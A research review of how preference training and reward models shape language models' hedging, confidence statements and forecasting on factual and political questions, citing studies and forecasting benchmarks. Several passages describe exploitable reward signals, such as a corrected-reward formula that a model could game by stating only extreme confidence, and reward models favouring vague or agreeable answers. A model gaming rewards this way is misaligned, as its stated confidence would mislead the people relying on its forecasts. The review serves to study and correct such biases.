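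An experiment in the same paper suggests why raters might dislike doubt. Twenty-five participants saw trivia questions with the opening words of a chatbot's reply, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or confident, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. A hedged answer leaves the reader with work to do, which could lower its rating even when the doubt is justified. Doubt often was justified for the nine chatbots in the paper, whose answers to multiple-choice questions were right 32% of the time when hedged, compared with 53% when worded confidently.

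Those chatbots date from 2023, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias against hedging in five reward models, including the one from the capital-cities test and one that led a standard ranking. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A sensible judge who knows the right answer would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, then a direct wrong one. All five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

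Fein and colleagues removed much of this penalty for hedging without retraining the reward models. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the "direction" that represents hedging. They then subtracted the part of the model's activity along that direction before it produced a score. After this change, the reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty for hedging phrases was largely separable from their ability to recognise a good answer.

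Explicit confidence labels were harder to correct. When Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers, the label that a reward model scored highest was only weakly related to whether the model could identify the right answer, with correlations from about 0 to 0.35. Removing the directions associated with the labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, evidently because this also removed useful information. A gentler correction left the second model's correlation near 0.35.

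The researchers had no such success in reducing the reward models' preference for agreeing with users. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, and attempts to reduce this also reduced agreement with users who were right. So it may be harder to train a model out of leaning toward the user's side in its forecasts than out of using too many or too few hedging phrases.

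### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Studies that ask models for a number come closer to forecasting. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two open models immediately before and after preference training. One, based on Llama3-8B, went through RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, and the other, Tulu-2-7B, went through DPO. Both answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards.

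The researchers then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took pairs of answers, one better than the other, and gave each answer a random confidence rating, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two versions of an answer differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently favoured the version with the high rating, even if the answer was the worse of its pair. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer a high one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without ratings. A model trained on such rewards can therefore raise its score by giving a higher confidence rating.

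In further experiments on six sets of questions, standard PPO generally made models more accurate but worse calibrated, as measured by expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. PPO also made right answers less likely to have higher stated confidence than wrong ones. This second effect matters for noncommittal forecasts because confidence ratings clustered near the top of the scale can be as uninformative as those clustered in the middle.

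Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, one of which retrains the reward model on answers with random confidence ratings attached, so that it scores high confidence above low confidence on answers raters chose and does the reverse on answers they rejected. With Llama3-8B, this reduced calibration error on a set of school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Asking for confidence ratings during training without correcting the reward model worked less well.

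The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. The procedure strips the rating from an answer, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. If *r* is the score, *r̄* the average and *s* the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected reward is

*r* + *w*(*r* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5).

The researchers set *w* to 2, and the formula then simplifies to

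corrected reward − *r̄* = 2*s*(*r* − *r̄*).

The model gains by stating high confidence in good answers and loses by stating it in bad ones. A confidence rating of 10 doubles the distance between an answer's score and the average, whether the score is above or below it. A rating of 5 leaves the distance unchanged, and a rating of 0 reduces it to zero.

Both remedies improved measured calibration, but the second remedy's formula rewards an extreme rating more than an honest middle one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of scoring one point above average and a 30% chance of scoring one point below. Its expected score is 0.4 points above average, so the expected gain is 0.8*s*, which is 0.56 for an honest rating of 7 and 0.8 for a rating of 10. A model that fully exploited the formula would state only 0 or 10, whereas a reward based on the Brier score would make 7 the best choice.

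Neither remedy uses the true answer, so developers need no extra data, but the reward model then determines which answers should get high confidence. Raters' verdicts usually follow the facts on capital cities or arithmetic, but they might not on politically charged forecasts. If raters marked down "party X has an 80% chance" because they disliked party X, either remedy would teach the model to attach low confidence to that forecast, however good it was.

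Older evidence that preference training harms calibration came from the probabilities models assign internally to possible answers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) included a plot of the model's calibration before and after preference training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) summarises this evidence as showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves. It also cites Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that the confidence a tuned model states in words is sometimes better calibrated than its internal probabilities.

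These results fit with Leng and colleagues' findings. Preference training could damage both a model's internal probabilities and its stated ones, but the internal ones more. Asking for a number would then be the better way to get an estimate from a tuned model, though the same question would have produced an even better estimate before tuning. The GPT-4 plot covers only internal probabilities, so it cannot show which way the model's written forecasts would move.

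Developers have published little to update this history. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None included calibration results, though all included scores on dozens of other tests. The clearest before-and-after evidence on stated confidence therefore comes from open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are far smaller and less capable than today's leading systems.

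Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also mention causes of overconfidence unrelated to raters' preferences. Most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score, and developers who train for high test scores end up training models to guess. Tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A chatbot's overconfidence is therefore no better evidence of what raters prefer than its hedging would be.

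### Where vague or hedged answers win

Reward models can penalise "I'm not sure" and still favour vague answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour five unwanted traits in answers, including vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Ordinary answers differ in too many ways to show which trait a reward model is responding to, so the researchers built pairs of answers that differed, as far as possible, in only one.

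The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite an answer to sound broad and comprehensive without going into detail. GPT-4o then rewrote the vague version to be specific again, at about the same length. The researchers compared these two rewrites, rather than the vague version and the original answer, so that both texts would carry the traces that rewriting leaves. The questions were about research on language technology, which ordinary participants might not know, so three of the researchers judged each pair themselves. The majority view counted as the human preference.

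Four reward models preferred the vague answer about 61% of the time on average, much more often than the human judges did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The researchers then trained the reward models on 1,000 extra examples in which a vague answer lost. This reduced their preference for vague answers by about 30 percentage points and their disagreement with people by about 23 points.

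Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may do well in training data because they are harder to prove wrong, so raters penalise them less. A 50% forecast has the same advantage, since no single outcome can show it to be badly mistaken. The parallel is loose, though, because the vague answers in this experiment made many claims without any sign of doubt, whereas "50%" is a precise claim. The people in the study also did not share the reward models' preference for vague answers. If models do learn vagueness this way, some of it may come from errors in the reward model rather than from what raters wanted.

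The best evidence that preference training can increase hedging comes from descriptions of images. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* used comparisons labelled by an AI judge, in which the preferred answers contained more hedging expressions than the rejected ones. After DPO on these comparisons, an open model used 2.3 times as many hedging expressions. On one set of 96 image questions, the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%.

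The researchers also hedged a model's answers to those 96 questions, for example by changing "there is" to "there appears to be", and had three recent AI models grade both versions. All three graded the altered answers slightly higher, by an average of 0.17 to 0.20 points over original averages of 2.1 to 2.4. They also judged that slightly fewer of the altered answers contained invented details, though the net change was only one to three answers per grader. The alterations also added a formal opening and a sentence of padding, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the hedges.

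Another comparison makes it more likely that the judge's preferences caused the hedging in the training data. The researchers relabelled pairs from the same pool of answers, using a measure of how well each answer's content matched the image. The preferred answers then had almost exactly as many hedges as the rejected ones, with a ratio of 1.02 instead of 1.48.

### Political answers that sound balanced

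Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to compare anonymous chatbot answers side by side, much as raters do in preference training, and say which way the answers leaned politically. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, covering answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views.

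The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). These answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". On whether to abolish the death penalty, for example, a Google model told to be neutral acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments for each side and noted that the states remain divided. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

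This supports part of the suspicion that preference training makes models noncommittal about politics. Answers with more ambivalent wording did better with the kind of people who might serve as raters, in a format similar to the one raters use. But the instruction changed the whole answer, and people may have liked the fuller account of both sides more than the ambivalent wording. The study also tested instructions given to models that had already been trained, so it shows what people reward but not what a model would learn from those rewards.

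In a later essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall breaks down the quality ratings by party. Republicans rated answers with a Republican slant higher than Democrats did, and the reverse held for answers with a Democratic slant. Yet Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher ratings to answers without a slant. This is closer to the case in which a compromise wins because many people prefer it to either extreme than to the case in which two camps of raters each reward their own side. But the slant and quality ratings came from the same survey, so some people may have called an answer slanted because they thought it was poor.

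Nearly all the survey's questions were about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty or expand school vouchers, so they had no correct answer that a neutral tone could obscure. Hall told Harrison that the researchers planned to test questions where the facts are clear, and that a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might itself come across as bias. The survey did not measure this, but if Hall is right, an accurate forecast of 80% could look partisan to readers.

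People also don't accept balance on every question. *AI's Political Architecture* recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was up to each individual. Google quickly fixed the problem. Hall calls the answer "mealy-mouthed" and thinks the model should have taken a position. By analogy, raters might accept a forecast of 50% for a race that seems open to them but mark down the same forecast for a race that seems settled.

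### How far the findings conflict

The studies differ in what they varied, who judged the answers and what kind of question they used, so their results look contradictory if readers assume "hedging" means the same thing in all of them.

| Study | Judges | Questions | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Relying on the Unreliable* | One reward model | Capital cities | Plain openings over "I'm not sure" |
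| Fein and colleagues | Five reward models | Knowledge, reasoning and mathematics | Direct answers over the same answers with doubt |
| Leng and colleagues | Reward models | Pairs from a general test of reward models | High confidence ratings over low ones |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Four reward models | Research on language technology | Vague answers, more often than people preferred them |
| *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* | Three AI graders | Images | Answers with hedges and added padding |
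| Harrison | American adults | Political values | Answers from models told to be neutral |

One natural explanation is that raters prefer confident answers when a question has a known answer and cautious ones when it doesn't. On a question nobody has a stake in, such as the capital of Mauritania, a rater who knows the answer gains nothing from a warning that the model is unsure, and a rater who doesn't know may take confidence as a sign of competence. But a confident answer on the death penalty takes a side that many readers will disagree with.

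That explains much of the pattern, but not the image descriptions. Anyone can check whether a bench in a photograph is empty, yet the AI graders gave higher marks to "appears to be empty". They were grading for invented details, and a softened claim may look less like an invention. The grading criteria can therefore matter as much as whether the question has an answer. InstructGPT's hedging may be a similar case, since its researchers partly blamed it on their instructions to raters. Raters told to watch for political bias could likewise favour noncommittal forecasts on political questions while still favouring confident answers about geography. This is conjecture, but developers could test it by giving the same forecasts to two groups of raters with different instructions.

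Doubtful wording is also different from a middling probability. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's about 80%" is worded more doubtfully than "The chance is 50%", but it gives a more definite forecast. A reward model that penalises doubtful wording might still score the 50% answer higher. The bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues measured could therefore push a model toward either bolder forecasts or flat statements of 50%, depending on which numbers usually come with caveats. If forecasters tend to qualify their bold predictions and state toss-ups without comment, a penalty on caveats would favour toss-ups.

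Confidence ratings are ambiguous for a similar reason. When a model answers a multiple-choice question and rates its confidence at 5 out of 10, it is estimating the chance that its answer is right. When it gives a party a 50% chance of winning, it is describing the election, and it could add that it is highly confident in that estimate. The bias toward high ratings that Leng and colleagues found would encourage the model to state high confidence without necessarily changing the 50%. It would push the forecast away from 50% only if the reward model treated "80%" as a more confident statement than "50%". That seems plausible, since confidence ratings and probabilities are both numbers that express certainty, but the experiments did not test it.

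Both the factual studies' evidence against a preference for hedged political forecasts and the political study's evidence for one are therefore weaker than they first appear. Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by showing Democrats and Republicans pairs of forecasts for the same event, identical in wording except that one says 50% and the other 80%, then repeating this with the favoured party reversed. They could add events of similar likelihood that have no political side, such as rocket launches. If people in both parties preferred 50% in the political pairs but not in the others, preference training on their choices would encourage the hedging that critics suspect. If members of each party preferred 50% only when the forecast favoured their opponents, the effect would depend on the make-up of the rater pool. If most people chose 80% wherever the polls supported it,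 something other than raters' preferences for particular numbers would have to explain any political hedging.

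## Do models hedge when they forecast real events?

Some models hedge when they forecast real events. Two large studies, published in 2024 and 2025, found that AI forecasts were too close to 50%, at least where the evidence was strong. One team blamed safety training and the other blamed RLHF, but neither tested its explanation. Models without recent news have also been confidently wrong. By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems performed about as well as professional human forecasters, so their final forecasts can't be badly hedged. But many of these systems adjust a model's raw probabilities before scoring, so the model itself may still hedge.

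### Right more often, but with a worse score

The safety-training explanation comes from Halawi and colleagues, who built the system that searches the news before it forecasts. They gathered 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites and set 914 aside for the final test. All 914 opened on or after June 1, 2023, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The system forecast each question on up to five dates, using only news published by then. Most of the dates came early (about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 for a question open for 70 days), so the system often had to forecast when even a good forecaster would have had little evidence.

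On each date the system collected articles, dropped the irrelevant ones, summarised the rest and made six forecasts. Three came from GPT-4-1106-Preview, which was told to argue both sides, weigh the arguments and check for over- or underconfidence. The other three came from the version of GPT-4 the researchers had trained on forecasts that beat the crowd. The final answer was a trimmed mean of the six, an average that limits the influence of outliers.

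On the test questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd of human forecasters on the same sites. Its forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 71.5% of cases, compared with 77.0% for the crowd. This was still a clear advance. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park had found that GPT-4 trailed the human crowd in a forecasting tournament. When Halawi and colleagues tested 14 models without giving them any news, the best scored 0.208 and most scored around 0.25 or worse.

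Most of those models would have done about as well by always answering 50%. Llama-2-13B did worse than that with one type of prompt, scoring 0.268, so it would have scored better if it had hedged more.

The evidence of hedging comes from a separate set of 840 older questions, which the researchers used to tune the system. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system did much better than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.246. When the crowd's forecast was within five points of 0% or 100%, the system's accuracy was 7% higher than the crowd's, but its Brier score was worse by 0.04. It rarely gave low probabilities, even to events the crowd considered very unlikely. Its scores also improved more slowly than the crowd's as a question neared its end, when the evidence should have become more decisive. Halawi and colleagues suggested the model hedged because of its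 safety training.

Judging by these numbers, the system was very cautious. If the 7% means seven percentage points, the crowd must have been wrong on at least 7% of the near-certain questions, which gives it a Brier score of at least 0.063. The system's score was then at least 0.10. Since its forecasts were nearly always on the right side of 50%, they must typically have missed by about 30 points to score that badly, for example by giving a 30% chance to events that almost never happened. But a crowd that is at least 95% confident should be wrong at most 5% of the time, so the crowd was somewhat overconfident on these questions and the system was right to be a little less sure.

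Such large misses are hard to reconcile with the finding that the system was well calibrated overall. Most of its remaining calibration error came from underconfidence near 0 and 100%. Yet standard recalibration methods, which adjust forecasts based on past errors, did not improve its scores. They should have helped if the system had moved every forecast toward 50%, like the forecaster in the earlier example who said 70% instead of 90%.

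The findings are consistent with each other if the system gave the same middling probability to very different events. For example, it might forecast 30% for 100 events, half with a true chance of 2% and half with a true chance of 58%. About 30 of the events would happen, so the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated, and adjusting the 30% figure couldn't separate the long shots from the open questions. This kind of hedging reduces resolution, not calibration. It could arise because the model could identify the long shots but avoided giving them low probabilities, or because it couldn't identify them. Only the first would support the safety-training explanation.

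The size of these differences also calls for some caution. On the 914 test questions, the system's advantage over the crowd on uncertain questions almost disappeared (0.238 versus 0.240).

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Forecasters who discussed the paper online with its researchers offered two other explanations. One was the way the forecasts were averaged. A probability can't fall below zero, so when several forecasts of an unlikely event disagree, the errors pull their average upward. Forecasts of 1% and 19% average to 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 4.6%. A trimmed mean reduces this problem when only one forecast is far too high, but not when two or three are. The researchers replied that they had not tried moving the averaged forecasts closer to 0% or 100% to compensate.

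The other explanation was that the system misunderstood dates. In one of the paper's examples of hedging, the system already had news from November 30 and had to forecast whether something would happen by the end of that day. A person would have given a probability near zero or one, but the system answered as if much could still change. If this was typical, the middling forecasts near a question's end were reasoning errors that a model with no safety training might also make. One of the researchers accepted the point and warned against drawing strong conclusions from hand-picked examples.

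The researchers' own training procedure could also have contributed. They kept only forecasts that beat the crowd, which on a yes-or-no question means being closer to what happened. Training on such forecasts could make a model overconfident. To prevent this, they discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's, so the model learned to write numbers at most 7.5 points from the crowd's.

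That might restrain a model that makes bold forecasts, but it would be very unlikely to teach a model to forecast 30% when the crowd forecasts 3%. It also could not affect the three forecasts from GPT-4-1106-Preview, which did not go through this training.

These alternatives don't rule out safety training, but the study could not isolate its effect. Developers had already tuned all 14 models to follow instructions, so there were no base-model forecasts of the same events for comparison. "Safety training" is also a loose term that could cover raters' preferences, refusal training or written principles. The study is therefore good evidence that one system avoided low probabilities in 2023, but weak evidence about why.

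### What happens when forecasts are stretched outward

A direct test for hedging is to move every forecast away from 50% and see whether accuracy improves. *AIA Forecaster*, from a lab at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports the clearest such test. In its system, ten copies of a model independently search for news and each make a forecast. A supervising model then runs further searches to settle any disagreements among the forecasts. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds of the resulting forecast by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%.

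The researchers tested the parts of this system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The table shows results for a single forecast, averages of ten forecasts with and without stretching, and the superforecasters.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten | 0.1140 |
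| Average of ten, log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average of ten, with a correction fitted to Halawi and colleagues' questions | 0.1104 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

Stretching improved the score by 0.0064, more than the 0.0042 gained by averaging ten forecasts instead of using one. Most of the benefit came from forecasts of 60–80% and 20–40%. The researchers took the factor √3 from earlier work on combining forecasts rather than fitting it to these questions. A correction fitted to the questions Halawi and colleagues had collected also helped, though less. Both results indicate that the averaged forecasts were too moderate, with a calibration slope above 1.

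The multiplier that worked best in hindsight was 2.27, which is substantial but smaller than the report's description of hedging suggests. According to the report, models often give about 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%. Correcting such a forecast would take a multiplier of about 4.3, so the typical forecast on this benchmark can't have been hedged that much.

The same test on people weakens the case for blaming RLHF. The researchers also stretched the superforecasters' median, which combined about eight forecasts per question, and it scored best with a multiplier of 1.72. The human median was therefore also too close to the middle, without any preference training. Combining forecasts based on separate evidence can cause this, as the bin Laden example showed.

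Averaging is unlikely to fully explain why the system's forecasts needed stretching, however. The ten forecasts come from copies of one model, which have the same training and find much of the same news. Averaging them should lose less separate evidence than combining eight people's forecasts, so the result should need less stretching, but it needed more. The difference could come from a tendency of the model to hedge, whatever its source, or from using a mean for the AI forecasts and a median for the human ones. It could also be chance, since both multipliers come from one set of questions.

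The report also includes two examples of a model's reasoning, but neither is strong evidence of hedging. One question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. OpenAI's o3 noted that the index had risen in about 61% of past months, considered 62%, and settled on 60%. The index did rise, but 60% still looks like a reasonable forecast given the historical frequency.

The other question was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. The model did hedge openly on this one, writing that it was cutting its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. It had estimated a 0.13% chance of the record falling in a given week, which implies about a 99.4% chance of the record surviving the month. However, the month included the Paris Olympics, and swimmers tend to break records at major meets, so part of the reduction made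 sense. Even if 99.4% was right, forecasting 97% added less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score.

Averaging can't explain the caution in that example, because it appeared within a single forecast. The model's answer also included a written reason for the caution, but that doesn't prove what caused the number, and the model could have picked up such wording by imitation.

The researchers found that rewording the instructions to the model did little to reduce hedging, so they relied on arithmetic instead. They did not compare o3 with a version from before its preference training, so their claim that RLHF causes the bias has no more experimental support than the safety-training hypothesis.

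Their test used events that had already happened, so some articles could have revealed the outcomes. A model that has access to the outcome but still gives it a 90% probability will look underconfident, and stretching will appear to help. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks. Removing every result that an automated check flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so leaks probably don't explain why stretching worked.

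The finding does not hold for every system. The same multiplier slightly worsened the averaged forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Assuming that all language models hedge, and stretching their forecasts by a fixed amount, would make some forecasts less accurate.

### Forecasts that were too bold

A model may not say 50% even when it lacks information, which is an obvious reason to do so. In August 2025 the AIA researchers had their system forecast prediction markets that were still open, so no article could contain the answer. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed. The system scored 0.1002 with search, close to the market's 0.1111, and 0.3609 without it.

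A score of 0.36 is far worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have earned. A forecaster who gave only 40% or 60% would have to be on the wrong side every time to score that badly, so the system was almost certainly confident and wrong about many of these markets. Its final step, which moves forecasts further from 50%, would have made such errors worse but could not have created them from forecasts of 50%. The model's knowledge was out of date, and it forecast as if little had changed instead of staying near 50%.

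Removing search did much less harm on ForecastBench, where the score worsened only from 0.1140 to 0.1230. The set of 64 markets is small, and prices can move quickly in the last days before a market closes, which would hurt a forecaster without news. Even so, the result shows that the same system can be too cautious when it has good information and too bold when it doesn't. A chatbot that answers a political question from memory may also be too bold.

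Results from Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs tournaments for AI systems, are harder to interpret. Metaculus applied Platt scaling to the forecasts that bots made in the first half of 2025. This method multiplies log-odds by a fitted factor and can also shift all the forecasts up or down. It improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant.

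The improvement shows that the bots were miscalibrated, but not necessarily that they hedged. Although the AIA researchers used the same kind of correction to stretch forecasts, Platt scaling can also shrink them. If the corrected forecasts were right, an error of about 13 points on every question would produce a gain of 0.016, whether bots that forecast 70% should have forecast 83% or 57%. Bots that predicted "yes" too often would also gain from a shift downward, with no stretching or shrinking. Only a fitted factor above 1 would show that the bots hedged on average.

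The habits of successful bot makers suggest that overconfidence was at least part of the problem. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of prize winners said they capped their bots' forecasts, for example at a set maximum. The share was 47% among the top 15 bots and 29% in the lower half of the winners. Bot makers described models that mistook an open question for a settled one and submitted a near-certain forecast. One such mistake can lose a bot more points than it gains from many correct bold forecasts.

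The survey can't show that capping forecasts caused the better scores, because bot makers who cap may be more careful in other ways. But the same bot can benefit from both capping its forecasts and stretching them away from 50%. It might give 70% when its evidence supports 80%, which stretching helps correct, and 99% when it has misread the question, where capping limits the damage. An average confidence level, or a single slope for all questions, would hide the difference between these two errors.

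### Level with professional forecasters

Most of the evidence above comes from models that developers have since replaced, and AI forecasting has improved greatly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also one of the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions tend to require more judgement than questions about economic or weather data.

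The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The institute plans a new round of human forecasts.

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving people and bots the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places.

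Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduced the standings for August 20, 2026, which had a bot first, a person second and AI systems in five of the top ten places. When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI system had won before.

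These results rule out severe hedging in the best systems' final forecasts, unless those systems know enough more than people to make up for the lost accuracy. A system that knew exactly what a well-calibrated professional knows, but halved its log-odds before answering, would say 75% when it should say 90%. That would add 0.0225 to its expected Brier score, about two-thirds of the gap between superforecasters and the public on the 498 ForecastBench questions, so the system would struggle to match superforecasters.

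These comparisons could easily miss milder hedging. The AIA researchers described their stretched forecasts, which scored 0.1076, as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', which scored 0.1110. The unstretched average scored 0.1140, and the test is unlikely to detect hedging that worsens the score by 0.003, since that is smaller than the gap it already failed to detect. The superforecasters' median was also too close to 50%, so a system could match it and still be underconfident.

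The comparisons are least sensitive to hedging on rare events because the Brier score barely penalises it. A model could overestimate the chance of every unlikely political event and still rank almost as high on a leaderboard that mixes those questions with hundreds of others.

The scores also measure finished systems, which may forecast differently from their underlying models. ForecastBench lets entrants search for news, combine several models and train them further. Cassi's system uses a group of models to forecast and another to analyse their reasoning before it produces the final number. In the autumn 2025 survey, 86% of the winning bot makers said they combined several forecasts. Developers can also move the final probability further from 50% or cap how extreme it can be. If preference training made a model hedge, a well-designed system might remove much of the effect, and its good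 score would show only that the hedging could be corrected.

Some systems may also be confident because they copy people's forecasts. On ForecastBench, models can see the current market price for some questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or combine market prices "with extra steps". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection matters here because a model that copies a price of 4% will answer 4% even if it would have hedged on its own.

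One of the models in the AIA tests would have done better by copying the market price. On 76 market questions, the model scored 0.103 when it had the price but no search, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). If the model usually adjusted the price toward 50%, that would be clear evidence of hedging, but the scores do not show the direction of its adjustments. Researchers could find out by comparing each forecast with the price the model saw.

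Good Judgment also argues that some supposed market questions test little political judgement, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. A system can do well on such questions with good statistics, and the answers have no partisan significance. Parity across a mixed set of questions therefore does not establish parity on politically charged ones.

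Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that most of the leading AI forecasters are specialised systems from start-ups, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Alexander expected these general models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. The lag could then matter little for accuracy, but a person who asks a chatbot about Trump's removal still usually gets a single forecast that hasn't been averaged with others, pushed away from 50% or capped.

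Forecasting bots already generate single forecasts before combining them. If their makers published these alongside the final forecasts, researchers could calculate a calibration slope for each model on events whose outcomes nobody knew at the time. A slope above 1 for single forecasts would show hedging that averaging did not cause. Developers with access to earlier versions of the models could then run those versions on the same questions, with the same news, to see whether the slope rose after preference training.

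## Do models hedge more on politically charged questions?

Nobody has yet shown that models hedge more on politically charged questions. In studies that sort forecasts by topic, models are about as accurate on politics as on other topics, and specialised AI forecasters readily give high or low probabilities to contested events. Ordinary chatbots have been more evasive, and in 2024 many refused to predict the US presidential election. But none of these studies compared a model before and after preference training, and most measured accuracy, which both hedging and ignorance reduce.

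### Forecasting scores by topic

Halawi and colleagues broke down their GPT-4 forecasting system's test results by topic. In the table, the gap is how much worse the system's Brier score was than the human crowd's.

| Topic | System | Crowd | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.004 |
| Healthcare and biology | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Politics and governance | 0.172 | 0.145 | 0.027 |
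| Science and technology | 0.143 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
| Education and research | 0.163 | 0.129 | 0.034 |
| Security and defence | 0.174 | 0.129 | 0.045 |
| Economics and business | 0.198 | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Arts and recreation | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.075 |
| All questions | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.030 |

The system's gap on political questions was slightly narrower than its overall gap and about half as wide as its gap on economics. The widest gap was on arts and recreation, where few people have a political stake in the answer. This is evidence against the system hedging much more on politics than elsewhere, which should have made its political gap unusually wide.

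The differences between topics are uncertain, and Halawi and colleagues warn against reading much into them. The economics gap is 0.024 larger than the politics gap, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.015 if the errors in the four scores are independent, so chance could explain it.

A more basic problem is that hedging and ignorance can produce the same gap. Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event a 90% chance, and a model with the same information gives it 74%. Hedging then adds about 0.026 to the model's expected Brier score, close to the gap on politics. Suppose another model lacks a piece of news that would put the chance at either 90% or 58%, with both equally likely. Without that news, 74% is the correct forecast, but the model's expected score is still about 0.026 worse than that of a crowd that has read the news. The gap on politics could therefore be narrow despite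 some hedging if the system had better information about politics than about economics.

Political questions may well have been easier to forecast, since news organisations cover politics heavily and later models also tend to do better on it. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models the same news summaries and asked them to forecast questions from Metaculus. Eleven of the 12 scored better on politics than on economics, with more than 80 questions in each category. OpenAI's o3, the best overall, scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics (lower is better). Lu suggests that economics was harder because many of its questions asked whether a statistic would fall within a narrow range, and language models tend to do worse with numbers.

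Two smaller tests had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that test, scored 0.172 on 24 election questions, compared with 0.187 on entertainment and 0.193 on sports. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models on 25 questions from each of six topics. When given no news, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had their second-best Brier scores on politics, behind geopolitics.

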